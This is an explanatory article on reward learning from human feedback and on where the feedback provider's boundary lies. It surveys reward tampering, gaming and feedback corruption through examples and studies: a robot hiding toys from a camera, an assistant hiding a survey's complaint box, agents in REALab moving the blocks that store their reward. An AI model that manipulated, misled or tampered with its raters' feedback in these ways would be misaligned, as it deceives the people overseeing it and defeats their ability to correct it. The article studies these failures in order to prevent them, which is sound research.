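# Where the boundary of the feedback provider lies in reward learning from human feedback

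## What a feedback provider is and why its boundary matters

Reward learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system infers the objective it should pursue from people's ratings, comparisons or corrections, then trains on that objective. Engineers use it when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a rule that defines it. Its best-known use is training chatbots. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), it played a decisive role in directing large language models towards human objectives.

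The feedback provider is the person whose judgements the system learns from. Most reward learning methods treat this person as an outside observer, separate from the world in which the system acts. But a system that works in someone's home, or talks with them every day, can alter what they see, how they feel and what they are willing to report. The line between the provider and the rest of the world is therefore a modelling choice that a designer can get wrong.

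### States, actions, policies and rewards

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a household robot that has to learn how its new owners like things done. Suppose the robot is tidying a living room. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as where the toys and books lie, where the robot stands and whether anybody is at home. An action is one thing the robot can do, such as picking up a book or opening a cupboard, and each action leads with some probability to a new state. The policy is the rule the robot learns in training for choosing an action in each state. The reward is a number the robot receives after each action, such as +1 for putting a book on its shelf or −5 for breaking a glass.

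The return is the sum of an evening's rewards, usually after shrinking later rewards by a factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected return. Researchers call the learner an agent and the world it acts on its environment.

In the textbook version, the designer writes the reward function by hand. For tidying, this is harder than it looks, because a robot rewarded for each object off the floor would also earn the reward by stuffing everything into the oven. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of such tasks. A rough, simple reward function for them will often produce behaviour that scores well without giving people what they wanted.

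### Learning the reward from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues let people judge the behaviour, in a procedure with three steps.

Reward learning from human feedback starts with a person watching two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. A database stores each pair with the person's answer, except for pairs the person could not compare.

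The next step fits a reward model, a learned function that predicts human feedback and stands in for it during training. Write $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the reward that the model predicts over the whole of a clip $\sigma$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving scores from pairwise comparisons, gives the probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\hat R(\sigma_2)-\hat R(\sigma_1)}}$$

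With predicted rewards of 3 for clip 1 and 2 for clip 2, the predicted probability that the person chooses clip 1 is $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 103 and 102 would also give 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Training then adjusts the reward model so that its probabilities fit the stored answers. If the person chose clip 1, the penalty is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If they chose clip 2, it is about 1.31, and training changes the predictions more.

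Finally, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximize the predicted reward. Because the rewards come from the reward model instead of a person, people had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, made in under an hour.

In the formula, the only systematic influence on a judgement is how good the clip was. Christiano and colleagues allow for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, but that error rate stays the same whatever the agent does. If the agent's clips come to look better than they are, the rater's mistakes depend on the agent's behaviour, and the fitting step counts them as evidence of higher reward.

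### The provider, and two assumptions about it

In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term "feedback provider" for the source of the supervising signal, whether human, automated or a hybrid. For the household robot, the feedback provider might be the owner alone, or the owner together with the phone app she uses to give ratings and the camera she uses to check the room.

The boundary of the feedback provider separates whatever the designer counts as the provider from the part of the world that the agent should act on. It could be drawn in several places, because several components help produce the reward. Metz and colleagues describe feedback as depending on the state of the human (what she knows, how tired she is), the state of the interface (what it shows her and which answers it permits) and the state of the agent. Software must then translate the raw signal into a reward.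 This is trivial for a slider, but a spoken complaint needs something like a sentiment classifier to turn it into −1.

Providers can also judge different things. A rating of how the room looks now covers only the present moment. With approval feedback, which Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) study in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, the provider judges an action as a whole, including its long-term consequences. The agent therefore only needs to take the action with the highest expected approval at each step.

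Designers usually make two assumptions about the provider. The secure feedback assumption is that the agent receives exactly the feedback the provider gave, whatever the agent does. The accurate feedback assumption is that this feedback reflects what the provider really wants.

An example from Kumar and colleagues shows the difference between tampering and gaming. An AI system manages an economy, and its reward combines indicators such as unemployment, inflation and GDP. Suppose it finds a way to influence the survey methods so that reported unemployment falls while just as many people are out of work. This is tampering, because the system has changed the process that produces its feedback, and the secure feedback assumption has failed. Now suppose the surveys work perfectly, but the list of indicators omits something people care about, such as clean air, and the system sacrifices it to raise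 GDP. This is gaming, because the system scores highly on a badly specified objective without changing the feedback process. Adding air quality to the list would fix this case of gaming but would not stop the system from influencing the surveys.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) draws the same distinction and excludes gaming from its definition of reward tampering. The related term "corruption" is used less consistently, and some earlier work applied it to both gaming and tampering. In the narrower sense, corruption is the difference between the feedback the provider would properly give and the feedback the agent receives. Kumar and colleagues build a formal model around this difference.

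### Four places where influence can enter

Between the state of the living room and the number that trains the robot, there are four places that the robot's actions might reach.

A robot can affect feedback by changing what the provider observes. For example, it might push toys behind the sofa, out of the camera's view, and its owner might then rate the room as tidy. Everitt and colleagues treat interference with the information a reward function has about the environment as a separate type of tampering.

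Another is the provider's state of mind. Over some weeks the owner gets used to a heap in the corner, or the robot's cheerful chatter puts her in a generous mood. She still sees the room accurately, but her standards or feelings have changed. Tampering that works through a provider's beliefs, feelings or preferences is manipulation. Hiding the toys comes close to manipulation, since it leaves her with a false belief.

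The robot's behaviour can also change the report and nothing else. The owner thinks the room deserves two stars, but she taps five because the robot starts vacuuming again at full volume after any rating below four.

That leaves the stored record and the reward function learned from it. If the robot shares a home network with the computer that keeps the ratings, some sequence of its commands might overwrite them. Everitt and colleagues point to a similar flaw in some versions of Super Mario, where a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game by making the right series of moves. A capable agent could potentially use this bug to maximise its score directly.

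The learning algorithm treats tampering at any of these places the same way. Kumar and colleagues observe that tampering with the function that computes the feedback is equivalent to altering its output at every step, provided the agent receives the same numbers. The place still matters for prevention, because locking the database does not help an owner who cannot see behind her sofa. The cases in the following sections differ in which of these places the agent can reach.

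The example of the toys behind the sofa also shows why the position of the boundary matters. If the designer counts the owner's tap on the screen as the provider's feedback, the rating arrived intact, the secure feedback assumption technically holds, and the problem looks like inaccurate feedback. If the designer instead counts the judgement the owner would have made with the whole room in view, the robot received corrupted feedback and has tampered. The facts are the same in both cases, and so is the feedback's being influenceable, meaning that the agent's actions could change it other than by doing the task better or worse. A designer who places the camera and the owner's attention on the provider's side of the boundary is unlikely to check for that.

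### The person outside the environment, or inside it

Reward learning usually treats the person giving feedback as a source of data outside the environment. Kaufmann and colleagues formalise this person as an oracle that the agent queries for labels, which give information about the reward. The oracle may be noisy, but it is not part of the environment's state, so in this model the agent's actions cannot change the person.

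The alternative places the feedback provider inside the environment, as something the agent's actions affect. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) compare the two views and argue for this one, which they formalize as an assistance game, a framework that comes in part from work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The human and the assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, but at the start only the human knows its parameters. The assistant's score depends on the true reward, and the human's actions are evidence about that reward. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to deceive, because fooling the human does not raise the score.

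Assistance games long looked intractable beyond toy problems. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant in a Minecraft-like world to help build a house when only the human could see the plan, which was one of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities. Working alone, a simulated human completed about 71% of the house with 200 block placements and removals. With the assistant, the pair completed about 80%, and the human took 158 actions. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated games in which the assistant observes only the human's actions.

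The inside picture requires a model of how people behave given what they want. Kumar and colleagues point out that designers of such Bayesian methods must choose this model in advance. They cannot learn it from data because nobody ever observes the true reward, and an agent may exploit any gap between what it infers and what the person wants. The inside picture also still has a boundary, which it moves inwards from the person to the person's goals. In the house-building game, the plan is fixed from the start, so the assistant can affect what the human does next but not what the human wants.

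How we model the feedback provider need not change the algorithm. Christiano and colleagues remark that their own method could be viewed as a cooperative game in which the human may only state preferences. The choice of model does change which kinds of influence the designer has a variable for.

### When influence pays

Influence over the provider can raise the agent's score only if the feedback arises in the world where the agent acts. Everitt and colleagues give two conditions for this. The agent must be able to cause an event, and the event must increase the reward that the agent observes. An agent in a simulated game whose reward arrives through a separate channel normally fails the first condition. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues thought that many deployments were secure because the reward was isolated from the agent's actions, often by a physical barrier between a robot and the computers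 that calculated its reward. They expected this to change as tasks came to depend on human judgement. The agent's influence over the provider depends largely on how closely the task and the feedback are entangled. A robot that moves objects can do its whole job without affecting its supervisor's opinions, whereas a chatbot rated by its own users affects its feedback provider with every sentence.

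In purely offline learning, people give all their judgements before the agent takes its first action, so the agent cannot influence the raters. It can still inherit their earlier mistakes. If raters scored confident nonsense highly, a policy that learns from those scores will tend to produce confident nonsense.

Reward learning is seldom purely offline in practice. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the generic algorithm as a loop that alternates between reward learning and policy training, so the agent's earlier behaviour shapes the judgements that train its later behaviour. Kumar and colleagues expect realistic offline systems to interleave phases of data collection, learning and acting too, which would again allow the agent to influence the feedback.

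The loop is useful because the agent's behavior changes during training. When Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward model only to comparisons from the beginning of training, it worked poorly. The agent later reached situations that the early clips did not cover, where the model captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long, repetitive volleys. Fresh feedback corrects this sort of gaming, but it also lets the agent influence the provider again. A designer who freezes the data to prevent tampering may therefore allow gaming.

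None of this requires the agent to intend anything. Suppose the robot, trying out actions more or less at random, shoves the toys behind the sofa, and that evening's rating rises from three stars to five. The algorithm raises the probability of whatever preceded the high rating, so the robot hides the toys more often, and further ratings reinforce the behaviour. In this sense, a behaviour has an incentive if the training process reinforces it. Uesato and colleagues define this precisely in two ways, one based on the policy a learning algorithm converges to and the other on the direction in which each update pushes the policy. Neither definition refers to motives. Kumar and colleagues concede that they have no principled way to tell an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to keep its feedback mechanism working, but they can measure how much corruption occurs and how well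 the agent does the real task.

Good behaviour today is therefore weak evidence that a system has no incentive to tamper. The robot may never have found the space behind the sofa, and Uesato and colleagues warn that incentives that lead to no tampering in present systems may lead to it in more capable ones.

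## An assistant rated by a survey

Kumar and colleagues give a small example of a boundary that fails without anyone attacking it. A personal assistant works on a user's computer and learns from a survey she fills in. The assistant can increase the screen magnification. This mostly changes the user's working environment, which is the assistant's job, and it may be exactly the right action if she has poor eyesight. But the survey appears on the same screen, so if the new magnification makes part of it harder to notice, the action has also changed the feedback.

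An engineer who listed the assistant's possible actions would probably file this one under display settings and think no more about it.

### The corrupt feedback MDP

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical description of states, actions and rewards, and the one used for the tidying robot. Kumar and colleagues extend it to a corrupt feedback MDP, in which feedback passes through a channel that may alter it.

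At time $t$ the world is in state $S_t$, which includes the user, her mood and her screen. The agent takes an action $A_t$ and sends the feedback provider a query $K_t$. The query can simply be the action itself, as if to ask how good it was, or it can concern an action that the agent has not taken. The provider's true feedback is

$$D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$$

where $\delta$ is the feedback function. The world then moves to state $S_{t+1}$. The agent receives only the observed feedback, which a corruption function $c$ produces from the new state, the query and the true feedback:

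$$\tilde D_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$$

Under the secure feedback assumption, $c$ returns $D_{t+1}$ unchanged. Without that assumption, an action can affect the rating received for it, because $c$ depends on the state after the action.

The model also contains a true reward function for the task, which the agent never observes and which is used only for evaluation. Whoever poses the task specifies this function and $c$, while whoever builds the agent chooses $\delta$, which could be a satisfaction score, a demonstration or advice about a hypothetical action.

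We use invented numbers to fit the survey into this model. The survey starts at 5 points and subtracts points for problems the user reports in a box near the bottom. An empty box counts as no problems. The user makes a small complaint even about good work, which subtracts 1 point, and complaints about poor work subtract 3 in total.

| What the assistant does | Deserved rating $D$ | Recorded rating $\tilde D$ | Corruption |
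|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Poor work | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Poor work, complaint box off the screen | 2 | 5 | +3 |

A learner that maximises recorded ratings will learn to choose the last row, which earns it a 5 each time while the user gets work worth 2. One accidental enlargement around the time of a bad job could be enough to start this behaviour.

Once the box is off the screen, good work and poor work both score 5, so the ratings no longer distinguish between them. If poor work is quicker, the assistant can collect more 5s per day by doing it. The magnification setting also stays in place until someone changes it, so a single action may alter every later survey. Kumar and colleagues note that designers may find such large and lasting effects easier to restrict in advance, but that any search that optimises observed feedback is also more likely to select them.

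Removing the magnification command would solve the problem in the table, but it would also stop the assistant from helping people who can't read small text.

### Where the provider stops and the corruption starts

The table attributes the effect of the missing complaint box to $c$. As with the toys behind the sofa, a designer could place the boundary elsewhere, in this case by defining $\delta$ as the score that the form computes from whatever the user typed. The true feedback in the last row would then be 5, and every entry in the corruption column would be zero.

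The agent's experience depends only on the combined output of $\delta$ and $c$, and many different pairs of functions produce the same output. The facts about the survey don't determine which pair to use. For their personal assistant, Kumar and colleagues choose a pair that attributes a lot to $c$. The true reward is the user's satisfaction according to her idealised preferences before any manipulation. Corruption is the difference between those preferences and the ones she reports, which depends on her mental state and on biases in the information she has. With this choice, the designer has to represent her mental state and her sources of information somewhere in $S$.

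The amount of corruption also depends on what $\delta$ measures. Suppose a supervisor reads misleading news. If the agent learns from her approval, the feedback is badly corrupted, because she approves of things she would reject if she were better informed. Her false beliefs would not affect the feedback if the agent learned from her bank balance instead.

This fits the model poorly, because the task already comes with a corruption function before anyone has chosen $\delta$. A single $c$ can cover both cases if the state indicates which type of feedback is in use. But the states of a corrupt feedback MDP have no internal structure, so the modeller has to work out by hand which corruptions are realistic for each type. The model also allows corruption only in the provider's output, not in the provider's inputs, so if the user overlooks a box, the modeller has to represent this as a change in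 her answer. Partly for these reasons, Kumar and colleagues use a simulated world, REALab, as their main model. In REALab, physical objects store the feedback, and the physics determines what can go wrong with it.

### Tampering or neglect

Suppose an assistant enlarges the text because the user is squinting, and this accidentally hides the complaint box. Another has learned to enlarge the text after every poor job. On a third computer, a software update enlarges everything overnight, and the assistant could bring the survey back into view but doesn't. After a poor job, all three users might leave the same rating of 5 in the database.

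Kumar and colleagues have no principled way to say that only the assistant that zooms after poor jobs has tampered. Appealing to motives won't help much, because the learner may not have any. Appealing to the proper working of the survey won't settle it either unless somebody says what counts as proper, and at what magnification.

Kumar and colleagues can measure corruption in simulation, where the designer knows both the value the feedback provider wrote and the value the agent later read. But the amount of corruption doesn't show whether the agent has an incentive to tamper. An agent can do its task well while corruption occurs, if the corrupted feedback is irrelevant to learning the task. An agent with no incentive to tamper can also cause corruption through random exploration, or because the environment corrupts the feedback by default. They therefore recommend considering corruption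 and performance together and comparing both with a baseline agent.

The baseline for the survey might be an assistant with the same powers whose users rate it on paper. If the survey-trained assistant enlarges the screen after 60% of its poor jobs and the paper-trained one after 5% (again, invented numbers), this is good evidence that the survey creates an incentive. We still can't tell which individual enlargements were tampering. A company running a real survey also lacks the written value, since nobody knows what a user would have typed in a box she never saw.

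### Trainers who mark on improvement

So far the user has had a settled opinion of the work, rating good work 4 and poor work 2, and the only question was whether that opinion reached the learner. Experiments suggest that people's opinions are less settled than this, even when nothing interferes with them.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats), with zero for doing nothing. The researchers told trainers that their dog was already bad, alright or good at the task and showed them what each level looked like. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them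 by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path.

Each trainer saw three walks. The researchers had programmed the dog in advance, so the feedback had no effect. In the first two walks, some trainers saw bad behaviour, some alright and some good. In the last walk, every dog behaved in the alright way. The comparison is between the groups' feedback on the first step of that walk, which was the same step from the same square in each group.

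Trainers whose dog had been bad gave this step an average rating of 9.8, with a median of 24. The average was −18.3 among trainers whose dog had been alright all along and −10.8 among those whose dog had been good. Ratings from the group that saw an improvement differed significantly from those of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, which could have been due to fatigue, but fatigue can't explain a difference between groups at the same point in the session.

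MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of an action:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the learner's expected return from state $s$ under its current policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is its expected return if it takes action $a$ first and then follows $\pi$. If an action is worth 3, its advantage is +1 for a learner whose usual behaviour is worth 2 and −1 for a learner whose usual behaviour is worth 4. This fits the direction of the results for the dogs that had been bad or good, but it fits the steady dogs less well. Their step was what they always did, so its advantage was zero, yet they received the lowest average mark. The experiment strongly supports the claim that feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour, but it gives less support to this particular formula.

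The dependence matters for learning algorithms that aren't designed for it. MacGlashan and colleagues simulated a trainer who gave feedback according to the advantage, and ran each learner 99 times on a small grid. TAMER, a method that treats each piece of feedback as a sample from a fixed reward function, failed to improve in 29% of runs. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, still did badly after 100 episodes in 14%. Their own algorithm, COACH, is designed for this kind of feedback and did best. With an ordinary task reward, which fits Q-learning's assumption about $\delta$ but not COACH's, Q-learning did well and the basic version of COACH did poorly.

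They also used TAMER to train a real robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving it many rewards in quick succession. When they later gave it a single reward for staying still, it moved off, because the algorithm treated the smaller reward as a downward correction to its estimate.

None of this implies that the trainers were doing anything wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that marking on improvement is useful because it gives the learner a direction at every stage and lets the trainer give less feedback once a behaviour is learned. Animal trainers learn to do it deliberately.

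But it does complicate the corrupt feedback MDP. The function $\delta$ takes only a state and a query, not the learner's history, so the modeller has to put the user's memory of the assistant into the state, and the assistant's behaviour shapes that memory. The same step scored about 28 points higher, on a scale of 100, after a bad history than after a steady one. A learner that maximises its total marks might therefore gain from working badly for a while and then improving, provided that it didn't lose too many marks during the bad spell. It isn't clear that this would be tampering, since the user saw everything and reported what she thought, and nobody touched the survey.

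### Raters with a mistaken picture of the world

A person's rating also depends on what she thinks will happen next. Most reward learning methods assume that she knows which states follow from which actions (the dynamics of the environment) as well as the learner does. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) tests what happens when people's beliefs about the dynamics change while their goal stays the same.

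The 211 participants helped an elf plan routes across a grid to a cookie without falling into holes. They all first saw pictures of both dry grass and ice, and the researchers then randomly assigned each person to play on one or the other. The researchers also randomly gave each person one of two texts. One said that the ground was stable and the edges of the holes were completely safe, and the other said that the ground was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Participants never saw the elf walk, so they could not find out which text was right.

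The best route differs between the two beliefs. In the researchers' model of the game, each step loses 1 point, falling into a hole loses 100, and on slippery ground the elf slips with probability 1/3 on tiles next to a hole. Stepping on one of those tiles therefore loses about 33 points on average, so a detour of several steps is worth taking, whereas on stable ground the extra steps lose points for no benefit.

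Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route beside the holes. They then gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging a proposed route into a better shape, and placing obstacles that forced the elf to replan. The researchers scored all three kinds of feedback by how close the resulting routes were to the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground.

The safe text reduced the perceived risk and moved feedback towards the routes suited to stable ground. In a mediation analysis, the change in perceived risk accounted for an estimated 0.59 standard deviations of this effect among participants who played on grass (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.92) and 0.33 among those who played on ice (0.15 to 0.55). The three kinds of feedback did not differ significantly, so switching from comparisons to corrections, for example, is unlikely to remove the problem.

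These estimates deserve some caution. The researchers randomised the texts but not the beliefs, so the link from belief to feedback rests partly on correlation. The texts also had a sizeable effect that did not pass through the measured beliefs (0.48 and 0.66 standard deviations in the two groups). Some participants may have done what they thought the text wanted, although the researchers tried to prevent this by describing the ground without recommending a route. Nearly all the participants were affiliated with one university, and the texts were much blunter than most everyday misunderstandings. Still, we would expect people's advice about routes to depend on whether they thought the ground was slippery, and the experiment makes it hard to treat that dependence as noise.

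A learner that assumes people's beliefs about the world are correct has to explain feedback based on a mistaken belief some other way. Shaheen and colleagues give the example of users who avoid a safe shortcut because they wrongly believe it is dangerous. The learner may conclude that these users prefer long routes. Shaheen and colleagues also cite Gong and Zhang (2020), who found that ignoring mistaken beliefs can lead a learner to infer the opposite of what people want. Gong and Zhang propose estimating a person's beliefs and reward function together.

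The study also bears on influenceable feedback. A few lines of text were enough to shift the ratings, and an assistant regularly writes text that its user reads. When it explains something about the world to her, it may correct a false belief and make her feedback more accurate, or it may instil a false belief that favours the assistant, and either could raise its score.

### What "true feedback" means

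An invented case combines these complications. The assistant checks that the user's original photos are safe, then deletes a folder of duplicates. If the user knew this, she would rate the job 4. She believes some of her photos are gone for good, so she would give it a 2. But the complaint box is off the screen, and the database stores a 5.

If true feedback is the rating she submitted, it is 5 and there is no corruption. If it is the rating she would have submitted if she had seen the whole form, it is 2 and the corruption is 3 points. If it is the rating she would have given if she had also known the relevant facts, it is 4 and the corruption is 1 point. We could go further and define it as the rating she would have given if she had also not remembered how bad the assistant was last month.

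Kumar and colleagues' definition for the personal assistant comes closest to the 4, because it refers to idealised preferences and mentions biased information. I think most designers would also want the assistant to learn from the 4, since it reflects how well the job served her. But the 4 is the hardest of these ratings to obtain. The 5 is already in the database, and the designer could recover the 2 by sending the form again. She would give the 4 only if somebody told her about the originals, and the obvious candidate is the assistant.

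The choice also affects what we attribute to the agent. If her false belief about the photos came from a friend, the assistant had no part in the resulting error in her feedback, so under the wide definition the error is corruption without tampering.

### When corruption can take any form

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows that if the designer can't say where corruption enters, even a very clever learner can't, in general, work it out from the ratings.

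Their model, the corrupt reward MDP, came first, and the corrupt feedback MDP builds on it. It has no queries. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and the agent observes

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ can differ from state to state. One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reward. They use "corruption" broadly, so that it also covers gaming.

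They measure failure by regret, the amount of true reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy for the world it is actually in. The worst-case regret is the largest regret across all the worlds that the agent might face. Their no-free-lunch theorem concerns a class of worlds $\mathcal M$ that allows every true reward function and every corruption function, with rewards on an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 1. For any policy $\pi$, starting state $s_0$ and time $t$,

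$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi,s_0,t) \ge \tfrac12 \max_{\check\pi}\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\check\pi,s_0,t)$$

So if we judge each policy by its worst case, even the best policy is "at most a factor 2 better" than the worst one, according to Everitt and colleagues.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image that the agent cannot distinguish from it. In the original survey world, good work deserves a rating of 4, poor work 2, and poor work with the box hidden 2. The mirror image reverses the scale by subtracting each deserved rating from 6, so the three options deserve 2, 4 and 4. The corruption changes to compensate, so the recorded ratings are still 4, 2 and 5.

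| Option | Recorded in both worlds | Deserved, original world | Deserved, mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Poor work | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Poor work, box hidden | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The labels in the left-hand column describe the original world. In the mirror world, what we called good work is bad, and the survey rates it too highly. The learner receives only the ratings 4, 2 and 5, which fit both worlds equally well. Each option's deserved ratings in the two worlds add up to 6, so every policy averages 3. The best option in each world deserves a 4, so every policy has an average regret of 1 per job, and its regret must be at least 1 in at least one of the worlds. The worst possible policy has a regret of 2. A learner that tosses a coin between good work and hiding the box has a regret of exactly 1 in both worlds, and no amount of further data would let it do better in both.

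Under arbitrary corruption, the agent can't learn the true reward, but it can still learn how the world responds to its actions, and it can hedge. The common summary that nothing can be learned is therefore too strong. The theorem is also about the worst case over a very large class, including worlds that nobody would take seriously. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. The theorem rules out a remedy that makes no assumption about corruption.

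Everitt and colleagues suggest that the designer guarantee that some states are free of corruption, such as those where the agent is back in the laboratory, and limit how many of the remaining states can be corrupt. The more obvious assumption, that observed rewards are always close to true ones, fails in their own examples. It also fails for the survey, where the hidden box moves a rating by 3 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

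Meeting both conditions may not be enough. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* constructs worlds that satisfy them and are easy to move around in, but where two idealised Bayesian agents still suffer close to the maximum regret. One tries to maximise observed reward, so its failure is no surprise. The other treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward and fails just as badly. The paper attributes much of the difficulty to a limit on ordinary reinforcement learners, which get information about a state's reward only while they are in that state. If the state inflates its own reward, the agent never receives contrary evidence.

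One solution is to let the agent learn about a state from another source. The user could rate Monday's work on Wednesday, on a phone that the assistant can't control, and a 2 from the phone would contradict the 5 from the survey. Decoupled approval develops a related idea. It assumes that the assistant's influence doesn't affect the rating the user gives on the phone. This is plausible for the screen magnification, but less so for anything the assistant has persuaded her of.

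Another option is to make the agent optimise less hard. A quantilising agent picks at random among the options whose observed reward is high enough, instead of always taking the highest. If 99 ways of doing good work score 4 and a single trick scores 5, an agent that picks with equal probability among all options scoring at least 4 uses the trick 1% of the time. This relies on good options far outnumbering corrupt ones.

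*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) shows that an agent can identify corrupt states if the corruption is sufficiently "spiky", meaning roughly that corrupt rewards differ sharply from those of neighbouring states. If a complaint box vanishes at 150% magnification and the rating rises from 2 to 5 as a result, that jump might well be such a spike. There would be no spike if a user slowly got used to poor work and rated it a tenth of a point higher each month.

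## Agents that can move the blocks storing their feedback

In REALab, a 3D simulated environment that Kumar and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2020, an agent steers an avatar past walls, buttons and gates to look for apples. The agent's feedback is the distance between two blocks in this world that the avatar can push, carry or throw. Most simulated environments instead deliver the reward through a software channel that nothing inside the simulated world can alter.

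Unlike the corrupt feedback MDP for the satisfaction survey, REALab needs no hand-written corruption function. If a block slides when the avatar bumps into it, the bump corrupts the feedback, whether or not anyone anticipated it.

### Registers, meters and feedback providers

A register is an object in the simulation that stores a value in one of its physical properties. The main kind consists of a base block and an offset block, and its value is the difference between their positions along one axis. To write a value, the software places the offset block that distance from the base block's original position. To read it, the software subtracts the base block's current position from the offset block's.

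Suppose the base block starts at position 0 and the software writes a 1 at every step. If the agent pushes the offset block from 1 to 8, the next reading is 8, but the software's next write returns the block to 1 and corrects the reading. If the agent instead drags the base block to −10, the reading becomes 1 − (−10) = 11. The next write puts the offset block back at 1 but leaves the base block at −10, so every later reading will be 10 too high until something moves the base block back.

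Kumar and colleagues designed the register this way to model both a momentary distortion of a user's report and a lasting change in her preferences.

A meter measures something in the simulation, such as the number of apples the agent has collected. It works from the true state of the simulation and writes to a register that the feedback provider can read but the agent cannot. The feedback provider is a function that the agent's designer supplies, and it has the same interface as an agent. It observes whatever the agent sees plus the values in some registers, and its actions write values to other registers. The designer may also build in knowledge that the agent is not allowed to have, such as the best policy for the task. This reflects how people know things about their own preferences that an agent has to learn from their feedback.

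For an ordinary reward-driven agent, a score meter writes the current score to a register. The provider reads it, subtracts the previous score and writes the difference to a feedback register, which the agent reads as its reward. The agent can interfere with the score before the provider reads it and with the reward after the provider writes it. It can also affect the provider's view, because the agent and provider share a view that depends on where the avatar is looking.

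In this set-up the agent can't tamper with the provider's own calculation, which happens in code outside the simulated world. A designer who finds that unrealistic can build more of the provider from movable parts. The provider has to remember the previous score to subtract it, and the designer could store that score in a register too. An agent that pushed the right block would then make the provider subtract the wrong number. Kumar and colleagues suggest this kind of extension for cases like the survey on the magnified screen, where it is unclear what counts as part of the provider. They don't extend it to the agent's own code and internal activations, which stay out of reach.

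### Apples behind a locked door

Uesato and colleagues trained several kinds of agent on a REALab task called Unlock Door. Small apples worth 1 point each lie in a large room. If the avatar stands on a sensor, a door opens to another room with a large apple worth 10 points. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small apples first.

The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the value in the feedback register at any point differed by more than 10.0 from the value the provider had written. They measured each result over 5,000 episodes and averaged it over 2 training runs with different random seeds.

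The standard agent received the true reward through the register and maximised its discounted sum. The approval agents learned from approval feedback and maximised only the next judgement. A neural network gave this approval in place of a person. The researchers had trained it beforehand on a version of the task with a protected reward, so its approval reflected which actions led to high scores. It did not check for tampering and never marked an action down for disturbing the blocks.

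| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a trained tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent with protected reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row gives the baseline. That agent gained nothing by moving the blocks, yet it disturbed them in 6% of episodes anyway.

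The standard agent learned to go straight to the registers and move them around, and on average it collected about one small apple's worth of true reward. Moving the blocks changed the recorded reward by far more than any apple could. The recorded returns were about 300 times their usual size, which made training unstable, and this agent's tampering rate varied by 20% across 3 seeds. The 78% is therefore a rough figure, but there is no reason to think the problem was small. A penalty for detected tampering failed once the researchers trained the agent against it. They suggest that a designer could instead use such a detector to decide whether to deploy a finished system.

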